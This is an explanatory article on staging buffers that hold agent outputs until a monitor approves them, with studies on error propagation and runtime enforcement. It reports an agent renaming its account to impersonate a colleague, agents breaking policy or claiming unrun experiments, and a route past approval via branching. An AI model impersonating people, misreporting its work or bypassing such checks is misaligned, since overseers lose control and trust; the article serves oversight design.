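# Staging buffers for unverified model outputs in agent pipelines

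## What a staging buffer is and what it prevents

A staging buffer stores one AI component's output and withholds it from the components that would use it until a monitor has checked it. The monitor can approve the output, reject it or replace it. Database and data engineers worked out most of the idea before today's language models existed. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups began building versions for systems in which language models pass work to one another.

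An agent here is a large language model (a program that generates text in response to text) running in a loop with tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes agents as combining the model's reasoning with tool use. An agent pipeline chains several agents, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

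The next four terms name roles, and the same component can fill different roles at different times. The producer is the model, agent or tool that has just made an output. A consumer is anything downstream that would use that output, such as another agent, a tool, a shared memory or a person. The monitor gives the verdict on the output, and it may be a short program, a second model, a person or a mixture of these. The gate is the point in the runtime (the software that runs the pipeline) that enforces the verdict. A held output is an output in the buffer that has no verdict yet.

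A staging buffer holds outputs back because mistakes can spread through a pipeline. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hallucinated fact (a false statement that a model presents as true) may do little harm inside a single agent, but in a pipeline it can enter shared state, trigger actions and distort later decisions.

### One wrong figure, with and without a buffer

In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), four agents write a financial report. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filing with the US securities regulator, an analyst computes yearly changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into a few hundred words of prose, and a reviewer checks the draft. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. The researcher writes that Boeing's cost of goods sold, roughly what the company spent on making what it sold, was $71.2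 billion, but the figure in the filing is $63.1 billion.

With no buffer, the analyst takes 71.2 as given and reports an increase of 8.3 percent on the year. That percentage is harder to check than the original figure, because a reader can look up a cost in a filing but has to find both inputs and redo the calculation to check a growth rate. The writer then reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, which gives the error an explanation. The reviewer doesn't have the filing either and can check only whether the draft is internally consistent. It is, so the reviewer approves it as sound analysis, and the user receives a fluent report with a cost figure that is 8.1 billion dollars too high.

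With a buffer after the researcher, the runtime places the same sentence in the store, where the analyst can't read it yet. A monitor that has the filing compares the numbers and finds 63.1 where the researcher wrote 71.2. For this job, the monitor can be a program that matches figures rather than a language model. It can reject the output and make the researcher try again, or replace the figure with the one in the filing. The gate lets the analyst read the output only once the figure is corrected, so the growth rate, the prose and the review all use 63.1. The rejected text stays in the store, where an engineer can examine it later.

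Singh and Pawar use the Boeing case as an illustration. Its error is about 13 percent, smaller than the 15 to 40 percent shifts they applied to dollar amounts in their experiments. In those experiments, 58.4 percent of planted errors survived a pipeline with one check at the end, compared with 16.2 percent in a pipeline with checks at every handoff.

Unverified outputs can cause problems other than wrong figures. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share a persistent memory, where one agent can reason from another's note and eventually make a tool call based on it. In one case, a faulty tool result is saved to a customer profile, and the profile remains the basis for a wrong refund even after someone has corrected the source. In another, an agent acts on a teammate's half-finished note. This second error can occur without any hallucination, because the note may have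 been fine once finished and the agent read it too soon.

### Logs, inline checks and buffers

Plenty of agent systems check outputs without having a staging buffer. What separates the arrangements is what the consumer can read, and when. In the example, with the analyst as consumer:

| Arrangement | What the analyst can read | When | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging with later review | The researcher's text as written | At once | Alerts people after the analyst has used the text |
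| Inline check | The researcher's text as written, or nothing | As soon as the check passes it | Stops the handoff; the check keeps no copy |
| Staging buffer | The approved text or a substitute | After the verdict, however long that takes | Keeps the text from the analyst; the monitor can supply a substitute |

Logging doesn't delay the pipeline, and it helps engineers find out what went wrong, but it doesn't improve the report in progress. A check at the very end of a pipeline likewise comes too late to help the agents inside it. In the version that Singh and Pawar tested, the end check could detect an error, but no agent ran after it to act on a correction.

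An inline check is part of the handoff itself. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a gate that accepts or rejects an agent's claim to have finished a task and deliberately never alters the work. If the verifier quietly repaired a failed patch and then recorded a success, the log would no longer distinguish checking from repair, and the verifier would in effect be approving its own work. This is a fair objection to any buffer that substitutes outputs. Such a buffer can address it by storing the original and the substitute as separate entries, each with its provenance (a record of who made it, from which inputs and in which version).

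Whether an inline check is enough or a buffer is needed depends partly on how long the check takes. A program that compares numbers in a few milliseconds hardly needs a buffer, but output that a person won't review until tomorrow has to wait somewhere the analyst cannot reach. Singh and Pawar's gates are closer to inline checks, since they run during the handoff and pass the text on with corrections noted. Their result is therefore evidence for checking early, and only indirectly for holding outputs in a buffer.

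Labeling an output as unverified and sending it straight on is simpler than staging it, but the label tends not to last. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that ordinary summarizers and memory tools often weaken or drop such a warning while keeping the claim it was attached to. An output's status therefore belongs in a structured field that the runtime controls. Some designs already work this way, such as *ContextNest* (2026), a system that governs what agents may read. It keeps staged entries out of an agent's context by default until a steward promotes them, marking them as approved for use.

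### Dirty reads and write-audit-publish

The older of the two ideas behind the buffer is a database rule against reading uncommitted data. *Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency in a Shared Data Base* (Gray, Lorie and colleagues, 1976) deals with programs that use the same data at the same time. Each program works in transactions, groups of changes that the database carries out or undoes as a unit. A transaction commits a change when it gives up the right to undo it, which makes the new value available to everyone. Until then the value is "dirty", and a transaction running at the paper's degree 2 consistency or better must not read another's dirty data. (Degree 2 corresponds to the setting now called Read Committed, according to *Granularity of Locks and Degree of Consistency in a Shared Data Base* (2016), a blog commentary on the paper.) The paper gives the example of a process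 control system in which one program records gauge readings, another computes the mean and a third displays it. Under the rule, the display never shows a mean that the database might later undo. But the database does not check whether the mean is correct. The writer decides when to commit, so even a reading from a broken gauge counts as clean data once it is committed. A staging buffer also stops readers from using uncommitted data, but it doesn't let the writer decide when to commit.

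Write-audit-publish, a pattern from data engineering, adds the missing check. Moffatt, in *Data Engineering Patterns*, credits its popularity to Michelle Winters's 2017 talk on data quality at Netflix, "Whoops the Numbers are wrong!". A job first writes new data to a place that no downstream user reads, such as a staging table or a separate branch. An audit then tests the data there, for instance for missing values or numbers outside an expected range. If the data pass, the job publishes them, which may mean copying rows into the main table, merging the branch or setting a flag that makes the rows visible. Until then, users see the old data. The documentation of Apache Iceberg, an open format for large data tables, gives commands to create an audit branch, write to it, validate it and then move the main branch forward to match. The typical audit is limited, however. It would pass a cost of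 71.2 billion dollars for Boeing, because the value is present, is a number and could well lie within the expected range.

Agent systems have adopted both ideas with little change. Li, Peng and colleagues cite the database rule when they explain why an agent's output should enter XFlow as a proposal, which the system can inspect, reject or revise before later stages rely on it. MemTX, the shared-memory system, hides staged records from other agents except at its most permissive read settings.

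Tagliabue and Greco combine the rule with the data pattern. Their agents repair broken data pipelines on a branch that production systems do not read. The owner of the data writes a verifier, a function that takes the branch and returns true or false, and the platform merges the branch into production only if it returns true. A run that fails halfway never merges, so its partial results never reach production. When they simulated a clash between two software packages, some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed to repair it, but production data was unharmed. The test covered only one kind of fault, and they call the work a feasibility demonstration, but it shows that the safety of production under this design does not depend on how good the agent is. A related proposal, *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), adds an engineer, who supervises the review and merge after the platform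 runs the verifier.

### What the guarantee covers

A staging buffer guarantees that no consumer uses an output before that output has a verdict, but it does not guarantee that the verdict is correct.

Suppose the monitor in the Boeing example is a language model that cannot see the filing and must judge whether the figures look reasonable. Costs that are off by 13 percent still look reasonable for so large a company, and Singh and Pawar use this same example to explain why models that judge by plausibility overlook wrong dollar amounts. The monitor approves 71.2 billion, the gate opens, and the report comes out as it did without a buffer, even though no part of the buffer has malfunctioned. Approving a faulty output is called a miss, and refusing a sound one is called a false rejection. Li, Peng and their co-authors concede the same limit for XFlow, whose formal checks control how outputs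 become shared but cannot make them certain.

The guarantee also fails if a consumer can reach the output by another path. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data platform on which agents work on branches and humans approve what goes into production. The team modelled the design in Alloy, a tool that searches for states in which a system breaks its own rules, and found one. A run fails after updating the first of several tables and leaves its branch open for debugging. Another agent starts a new branch from that unfinished state and later merges its work into production, along with the half-done update. Forbidding branches that start from other branches would prevent this, but it would also block legitimate uses, and the paper leaves the problem open. In the four-agent pipeline, the equivalent would be an analyst who cannot read the held text but can read a shared notebook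 in which the researcher has also written 71.2.

A guarantee can also be narrower than it sounds. MemTX blocks irreversible tool calls, such as refunds, while any tentative record is in flight outside the set that the task could see when it began. If the task declares effects outside the system, that set must also contain at least one record that has passed every check. Li, Wang and colleagues specify that this requires only one such record somewhere in the set, not that the refund's own inputs passed. They enumerated 5.5 million states of a reduced version of the system and found no violation, which is good evidence for the rule as worded but not for any broader guarantee. Their tests with actual language models exercised only the first, weaker condition.

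A monitor may never return a verdict, because it has crashed or the reviewer has gone home. In that case, a fail-closed buffer holds the output and the pipeline waits, while a fail-open buffer releases the output, and the guarantee no longer holds for it.

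## Where in an agent pipeline to place the buffer

A chain of four agents has four places for a buffer, one after each agent. Every buffer adds a wait, so most teams will have to choose which outputs to hold. Two research groups planted errors in pipelines and tracked what happened to them. Their advice seems to conflict. Singh and Pawar recommend checking straight after the first agent, and they consider a check between the third and fourth agents a waste when money is limited. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) recommend giving priority to the last step. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two groups measured.

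### How errors become harder to find

Singh and Pawar used the four-agent pipeline from the Boeing example with questions from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions, with expert answers, about real company filings. They left out ten that produced no numbers to alter and turned the other 140 into longer, multi-part assignments. A script then changed two or three numbers per question in the researcher's output, 346 in total, before the analyst received it. The script shifted percentages by 3 to 12 points, and dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent.

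Two detectors then examined every agent's output. One was a language model, GPT-4o, acting as a forensic auditor without access to the right answers. The other was a program that compared the numbers in the text with the reference answers, extracts from the filing, and the researcher's text from before the script changed it.

| Output examined | GPT-4o as judge | Number-matching program | Caught by at least one |
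|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors lose the most between the researcher and the analyst, where a figure from the filing turns into a growth rate or a ratio. The reviewer makes little difference because it edits the text and calculates nothing new.

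Singh and Pawar take the decline as a sign that the pipeline disguises errors. That is probably part of the explanation, but the percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including any that were no longer in the text for the detector to find. In a later run with a different model, 39.3 percent of the planted errors were missing from the final report even though nothing checked for them. Some of these may still have affected a growth rate that the analyst computed from them. The published rates don't distinguish errors the detector missed from errors an agent had already dropped or fixed.

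A better judge catches more errors, up to a point. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to find, to several models with the same instructions. Llama-3-70B caught 51.4 percent of the errors, GPT-4o 72.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7 and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0. All of them did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, where a wrong figure more often looks plausible. Newer models may score higher, but without the filing they would still struggle to catch plausible errors. Singh and Pawar don't report false-rejection rates for these judges, and a judge can raise its detection rate by flagging more outputs, whether or not they are wrong.

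### What three gates added

For their main comparison, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it three ways. With no checks, 60.7 percent of the planted errors survived. As noted earlier, 58.4 percent survived when the number-matching program ran only after the last agent, and 16.2 percent survived when it ran at each of the three handoffs. Checking at every handoff also raised the share of reports without a planted error to 68.6 percent, from 18.6 percent with no checks. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

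The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the end check could flag errors but not act on them. The error survival rate with that check was therefore bound to be close to the rate without checks, and the difference of 2.3 points may be chance variation between runs. A staging buffer in the same place could have withheld the flagged reports, and there would have been many errors to flag, since the program in the earlier experiment still recognized 67.1 percent of those in the reviewer's output. Singh and Pawar did not test an end check that could send a report back, which would have separated the effect of checking early from the effect of being able to correct errors.

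The design also favors the gate after the researcher. Every error was introduced at the researcher stage, so the first gate could check all of them as raw figures, and no new errors appeared before the later gates. The first gate can't catch an error the analyst makes afterward, such as dividing two correct numbers the wrong way round. All three gates could also look up reference values. A real monitor wouldn't have these, because a company that already had the right answers wouldn't need the researcher. The monitor would have to find the figures in the filing and would make some mistakes.

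The gates caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the errors, in pipeline order. Singh and Pawar turn these into escape probabilities, the chance that an error gets past each gate, and multiply them:

P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

On this calculation the three gates together should catch 89.4 percent of the errors, but they caught 76.9 percent. The multiplication is valid only if each gate's rate was measured only on errors that earlier gates had missed, and the published confidence intervals suggest otherwise. The interval around the second gate's 51.7 percent runs from 46.2 to 57.2, which is about right for a sample of all 346 errors. A sample of only those that got past the first gate would give an interval roughly twice as wide. So the second gate's catches seem to include many errors that the first had already flagged.

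The first gate flagged 261 errors and missed 85. The second and third gates together caught 5 of those 85. If the gates' misses had been independent, the second gate would have caught about 44 and the third about 4 more.

The likely reason is that all three gates ran the same program. A value that the program can't match because of its format, such as 71200 in place of $71.2 billion, can pass through at every handoff. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference between the predicted 10.6 percent survival and the measured 16.2 percent to formatting, rounding and unit conversion. A second buffer with an identical monitor is therefore poor protection against whatever the first one missed. The formula behind the 10.6 percent prediction also produced their forecast that 8 to 12 percent of errors would survive a six-agent pipeline with gates, so that forecast is doubtful too.

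One gate may not be enough. With gates in place, 70.2 percent of the planted values still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2 percent without them. The reduction was larger in the writer's output, one step later, where 24.6 percent remained with gates and 65.9 percent without them. The analyst didn't always act on the corrections that the first gate attached. The second gate found few new errors, but it may have helped by repeating a warning. Singh and Pawar didn't run a pipeline with only the first gate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the later gates contributed.

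Some of that 70.2 percent may also be harmless. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents plan a trip and some of them receive wrong details, such as a different destination. The original scoring compared each agent's text with reference facts and counted an error against an agent that was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Similarly, an analyst who writes that the researcher's 71.2 should be 63.1 has the wrong number in the text. A monitor late in a pipeline can make the same mistake as the original scoring and reject a sound output because it quotes an error in order to correct it.

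### Where a fault does the most damage

Ro and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, studied how much worse the final answer gets if a given step goes wrong. They had a language model plan workflows for reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, which gave them more than 100 different workflow graphs and over 15,000 recorded runs. Each node in a graph is a step, and the arrows show which later steps use its output.

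They began by running a workflow normally and recording its final answer. Then they broke one node, reran everything downstream of it and measured how far the accuracy of the answer changed. About 53 percent of the faults replaced the node's output with a bad one, 29 percent altered its instructions and 19 percent removed context that earlier steps had passed on. These proportions follow an earlier study of how often each kind of failure occurs in multi-agent systems. The average over all faults is the node's vulnerability:

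vulnerability(n) = E[Δ]

Here Δ is the change in the final result that a fault at node n causes, and E is the average over the faults. Ro and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that random variation in the answers wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of a fault.

Final nodes were the most vulnerable, followed by initial nodes. Errors in the nodes between them did less damage because later steps often corrected them. Among these middle nodes, those that combine many inputs were more dangerous. Surprisingly, the number of steps that read a node's output made little or no difference to the harm its errors did.

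The placement algorithm turns this ranking into a list, with the final node first, then the initial node, then the other nodes from most inputs to fewest. With a budget of k verifiers, it selects the first k nodes. Suppose a planner splits a question among three researchers, an analyst combines their results, a writer drafts the report and a reviewer edits it. With a budget of three, the algorithm selects the reviewer, the planner and the analyst, who has three inputs. With a budget of one, it selects only the reviewer. In the simpler Boeing chain with a budget of two, it would choose the reviewer's output and the researcher's, whereas Singh and Pawar would choose the researcher's and the analyst's.

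Ro and colleagues compared their rule with random and evenly spaced placement, using the same method to pick a verifier for each node, and got higher accuracy with fewer verifiers. But those are weak baselines, and they didn't compare the rule with one that starts at the first step, which is the comparison relevant to Singh and Pawar's advice. The agents also ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger model might fix more of the errors made by earlier agents.

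The high rank of the final step follows almost directly from the method. If the last node's output is wrong, the answer is wrong, and no later step can fix it. Singh and Pawar planted all their errors at the start of the pipeline and measured how easy they were to detect, so the two rankings measure different things. The checks in the two studies also had different capabilities. The verifiers in Ro and colleagues' system can revise an output, so a check on the last step can still improve the answer.

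A team choosing where to put a buffer also needs to know how often each step fails in normal use, which neither ranking includes. Ro and colleagues based their mix of faults on real failures, but they planted faults at every kind of node. A final step that only changes formatting might be very vulnerable by their measure but rarely fail. The studies' results all support a check on the first step. The case for checking the last step depends on whether the check can stop or change the answer.

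### Whether later agents repair errors

A buffer in the middle of a pipeline is less useful the more mistakes later agents fix on their own. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. It split each answer into claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported or false content. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, which suggests that agents mostly repair errors as they go.

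GPT-5.3's average score across the whole benchmark matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's matches the average for third agents just as closely. It seems that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always third, with DeepSeek-V3 between them. If so, some of the decline could be because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 in any position.

A separate test ran the three models in every possible order, and its results suggest that both effects are real. Chains that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271, while chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of last model clearly matters. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 in first position, so if the two sets of runs are comparable, it also did better when it had two earlier drafts to work from.

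Jamshidi and colleagues also followed claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 percent of them and made another 19.4 percent less wrong by weakening them. It left the error in place in 21.3 percent, made it worse in 7.3 percent, and dropped the claim in 11.4 percent. Some of the improvement therefore comes from saying less, but factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains. A single agent scored 0.792 working alone and 0.815 with retrieved documents, so giving one agent the source improved accuracy more than adding agents did.

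These agents had advantages that Singh and Pawar's lacked. Each received the original question and everything earlier agents had written, and the questions covered subjects that language models know well. An agent can correct a false statement about chloroplasts from what it learned in training, but is much less likely to know Boeing's costs for a particular year. A buffer in the middle of the chain matters most when later agents depend on a private document, database or tool result that they can't see.

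Agents can fail to act on evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems with naturally occurring errors. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents rescue a run. But it suggests that an independent monitor could have stopped many of these errors using information already in the pipeline.

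The same runs also support checking early. The fault that led to the failure arose a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared after another 67 percent. The study's design favors an early result, because Wang and colleagues asked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure and used a language model, Claude, as the annotator. They compared Claude's answers with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude had placed the origin earlier in 37. They point out that the two can differ, since a run can go wrong before the decisive mistake.

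A team can also measure its own pipeline and not rely on a general rule. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run the same task with and without a planted error and record how far each agent's input and output change. From these pairs they estimate two matrices for each agent:

change in input = A × (changes in incoming messages)

change in output = M × (change in input)

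The matrix A describes how errors in the messages combine in what the agent reads, and M describes how the agent passes on, reduces or enlarges them. The method feeds each agent's predicted output into the next agent in the workflow to forecast the effect on the final answer. Across three Qwen models, its ranking of conditions by susceptibility to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents.

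Yu and colleagues also use such measurements to pick an agent that needs help. They choose the one whose work has deteriorated more than the problems it inherited can explain, and give it retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16 percent more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The accuracy gain includes the benefit of having documents at all, so it doesn't by itself show how much the choice of agent added. The experiment also didn't test holding the agent's output. Still, an agent that adds errors of its own is an obvious candidate for a buffer.

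### Buffers in five kinds of pipeline

In a chain like the Boeing one, the first buffer should go after the researcher, where the monitor can still compare a figure with the line in the filing it came from. If there is money for a second, it should go between the reviewer and the user, with a monitor that can refuse the report. Neither buffer checks the analyst's or the writer's work before it is passed on. If the analyst miscalculates a growth rate, the writer will use it, and the last monitor has to recognize the mistake in finished prose. A third buffer after the analyst could catch the mistake with a program that redoes the arithmetic.

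A buffer can be worthwhile even where errors are not especially common if the next step takes a lot of time or compute. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, notes that some systems check whether an output has a valid format before they start a resource-intensive step that depends on it. This check is quick and can prevent a long computation that would fail, but it does not catch a wrong number in a correctly formatted output.

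In a branching workflow with a join, several agents work in parallel and another combines their results. For example, three researchers might separately collect Boeing's costs, revenue and debt for an analyst to combine. A buffer on each branch lets the monitor compare every figure with the filing, and the analyst starts when all three have passed. Singh and Pawar recommend gates at such merge points, although they tested only a straight chain. Ro and colleagues' finding about nodes with many inputs supports checking near the join, but their verifier checks the joining node's output, one step later than a buffer on the branches.

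A buffer on each branch and a buffer after the join catch different errors. If one researcher agent reports a figure for a fiscal year and another reports one for a calendar year, both figures can be correct, and a monitor that examines each branch alone will approve them. The mismatch appears only when the analyst agent divides one by the other. A buffer after the join can catch it, but by then the original figures have been combined into a ratio. Agreement between branches is also weak evidence when they share a source. Three agents that read the same faulty table can return the same wrong number, and a majority vote will confirm it.

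In other pipelines, an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work, assigns parts of it to worker agents and assembles their results. The natural place for a buffer is between the workers and the orchestrator, so that one worker's mistake doesn't affect the next round of assignments. This leaves the plan unchecked. Of the original faults in the 95 failures Wang and colleagues studied, 37 arose while an agent was setting the scope of the task or choosing a plan, an action or a delegation. If a worker carries out a bad assignment correctly, a monitor that compares the result with the assignment won't detect the problem. A buffer that holds the orchestrator's plan for checking before any worker starts covers this case.

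Checks before and after the work can complement each other. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a research system with one gate that checks the plan's requirements before any code runs and another that checks the resulting files afterwards. False claims fell from 100 percent without gates to 25 percent with only the later gate, and to zero with both. The gates mainly check for evidence that a run finished, such as an identifier and the required files, along with any performance figures the plan specified. They can stop an agent from reporting an experiment it never ran, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from a finished experiment.

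The last buffer in an agent pipeline has to sit directly before the user, outside the software that runs the agents. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four specialist workers. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A buffer on the orchestrator's output would not have received that answer.

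When an agent keeps working or revising in a loop until it decides that it is done, a buffer can hold the output of every round or only the final result. Holding only the final result takes less work and keeps a bad result away from the rest of the pipeline, but an early mistake can still affect every later round. A buffer inside the loop catches the mistake sooner but needs a verdict each round. Yu and colleagues treat each round as a separate node, so a loop with four rounds becomes a chain of four steps. A buffer inside that loop therefore requires four decisions, each of which could be a miss or a false rejection.

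Holding the output of every round can also keep a loop from finishing if the agent's drafts keep getting rejected. *VReAct* (2026) places its verifiers outside the agent's loop, and the controller that runs the agent prevents it from continuing past a rejection. Each level of checking allows a limited number of rejections. Once a level reaches its limit, the system gives no answer and reports which level failed.

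An exit buffer does not protect against actions the agent takes while the loop is running. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing done and the account still under the wrong name. An exit buffer would have had no finished result to examine, and the company's user directory had already been changed. Preventing that change would have required holding the rename before it took effect.

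When agents share a memory, the buffer belongs at the point where records are written, before other agents can read them. Singh and Pawar also recommend this, though they didn't test it, because every later reader inherits an error in persistent memory. The buffer has to cover every route into the memory, including automatic summaries and imports from other systems. It doesn't fix errors already in the memory, and it can't catch a false conclusion that an agent later draws by combining two correct records.

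Approved records can also go out of date. A customer's balance can be correct when the monitor approves it and wrong an hour later, while the memory still lists it as approved. Wang and colleagues list recording where stored facts came from and rechecking beliefs against the outside world among the controls that would have reached most of the failures they studied. For a shared memory, that means checking a record again when an agent reads it if it may have changed.

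## How an output is stored, versioned and kept from readers

A buffer needs a record for each output that lets the runtime determine whether anyone has approved the text and who may read it. XFlow, designed by Li, Peng and colleagues, keeps unusually detailed records. A developer writes a workflow as a readable document containing small blocks of code, and a compiler turns the document into a program that the runtime enforces.

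### From proposal to shared state

XFlow stores each value in a typed slot called a symbol. The slot exists before any agent runs, and its first state is "unknown". When the researcher in the Boeing pipeline returns a cost figure, the state changes to "proposed". The runtime then checks that the researcher has permission to supply this value and that the value has the declared type and format. If both checks pass, the state becomes "validated". Once the value satisfies its commit policy, which can require a person's approval, it becomes "committed" and later stages may rely on it. While it waits for that approval, its state is "pending human". If it fails a check or the person refuses it, it becomes "invalid".

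The researcher agent returns a structured message instead of writing to the slot directly, and the runtime copies only the declared fields into symbols. Everything else the agent wrote stays in a log for auditors and has no effect on the workflow. For example, if a reviewer agent praises the work but leaves the approval field empty, the work is not approved. When several values arrive together, the runtime accepts all of them or none, so later stages never read a partial update.

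Two of the state names can mislead. "Validated" means only that a value has the right form, as 71.2 billion dollars does. A "committed" value may not have been approved, because a symbol with the commit policy "auto" needs no further review after the structural checks. One sample protocol gives a draft this policy. A reviewer agent judges the draft separately, and a rule uses its verdict to choose the next stage. This can stop a bad draft only if every stage that might use the draft comes after such a rule. A developer who wants a staging buffer has to choose a commit policy that waits for the monitor.

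### What the record contains

The XFlow paper shows the record of a document that a person must approve. The table below gives a similar record for the researcher's wrong figure, assuming the monitor is a person who has Boeing's filing.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 71.2 billion dollars | The monitor judging a paraphrase of the output |
| State | Pending human | The analyst using the figure before the verdict |
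| Committed value | None | A new proposal overwriting an approved figure |
| Producer | Researcher | Confusion over which agent has to correct the figure |
| Provenance | The researcher's first turn, with its prompt and raw reply | A figure that nobody can trace |
| Version | 1 | An approval of one draft carrying over to the next |
| Source policy | Only the researcher may propose | The writer changing the cost to suit its prose |
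| Commit policy | Requires a person's approval | The figure becoming shared because its format is right |
| Freshness | Fresh | Later stages using a result whose inputs have changed |

XFlow combines producer and provenance in one field, a reference to the agent's turn. That reference leads to what the researcher read and wrote, but the monitor in this example also needs the line in the filing. A record for this pipeline should therefore include the page number and some way to identify the exact copy of the filing.

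Storing the proposed value separately from the committed one lets an approved figure stay in use while a revision waits to be checked, as in write-audit-publish.

The runtime has to fill in the producer field itself, because an agent that controls its own identity can change it, as the agent that renamed its account to "Alex Turner" did. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that does this for messages between agents. The host adds the sender, the time and an identifier to each message, and the model's tool for sending messages has no sender field.

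### Two other designs

*ContextNest* stages data that an agent fetches from an outside service, such as the open tickets in a project tracker. The system saves the result with a timestamp and the identity of whoever triggered the fetch. Queries from the same session still return the staged entry. Other queries exclude it by default, but any query can explicitly ask for staged entries, which lets reviewers find them.

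The session exception is reasonable for the agent that fetched the data, because it has already seen the result. But if all four agents in the Boeing pipeline shared a session, the analyst could read the researcher's entry before anyone had reviewed it. ContextNest's staging mainly serves auditors, who may need to know months later what an agent read from a service that has since changed. By default, the system deletes entries after 30 days if nobody promotes or pins them, and keeps a hash to show they existed.

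In ContextNest's governed mode, promotion turns an entry into a draft, which a reviewer other than its author has to publish. The software enforces this rule when an entry's status changes, so a faulty user interface can't bypass it. In the default, ungoverned mode, promotion publishes the entry at once, without this review.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, replace conversation between agents with a shared structured document. An agent that wants to change the document submits a patch, a list of edits that each name a field and a new value. A program called the kernel applies the patch to a temporary copy and decides by a fixed rule:

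accept = valid syntax AND permitted fields AND patch applies AND result fits the schema AND result obeys the task's other rules

If any condition fails, the shared document stays unchanged, and the log records the patch and why it was refused. Permissions are set for each field. For example, an agent that extracts claims can add new ones, but only a verifier agent can change a claim's status. A staging buffer needs the same separation, or a producer could mark its own work as approved.

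Zhang and colleagues injected 200 faults of each of several types into PatchBoard and into a structured shared memory without PatchBoard's kernel. PatchBoard kept out all malformed patches, edits with a wrong path or type, and unauthorized edits, while the simpler memory let in between 18 and 52 percent of them. But PatchBoard still accepted 43 percent of false claims, because a false claim can have a valid format. The simpler memory accepted 66 percent.

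PatchBoard's temporary copy exists only during the kernel's check, so the design is closer to an inline check than to a buffer. A claim that the verifier still needs to check is already in the shared document, with a status field that marks it as unverified. Read permissions apply to locations in the document, so an analyst with permission to read the list of claims could also read the unverified ones. To prevent this, a developer would have to store unverified claims in a separate location.

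### Why the runtime has to enforce the hold

Giving the analyst an output with an instruction not to use it yet is simple but unreliable, because a language model's output can depend on anything in its context and models do not follow instructions reliably. Li, Peng and colleagues showed how unreliable instruction-following can be by testing a plain agent and the same agent under XFlow on τ³-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with company policies. They counted how often the agent completed the task, how often it complied with the policy, and how often it did both.

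| Domain and model | Task success, plain → XFlow | Compliance, plain → XFlow | Both, plain → XFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3.5-9B | 65.5% → 63.2% | 96.5% → 100.0% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Airline, Qwen3.5-9B | 61.2% → 62.0% | 91.8% → 100.0% | 56.2% → 62.0% |
| Telecom, Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% → 56.1% | 77.2% → 82.5% | 43.3% → 46.3% |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.6% → 85.8% | 95.6% → 99.1% | 83.7% → 85.0% |
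| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.6% → 85.7% | 87.8% → 93.9% | 71.6% → 80.4% |
| Telecom, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.1% → 100.0% | 63.7% → 100.0% | 63.1% → 100.0% |

In the telecom tasks, the plain DeepSeek agent nearly always reached the right result, but it broke the policy in more than a third of its runs. An airline case shows how this can happen. A customer wanted to change the name on a reservation, and the agent asked whether her date of birth was still correct. When she said yes, the agent took this as permission to make the change. Under XFlow, the agent had to wait until she had confirmed the name change.

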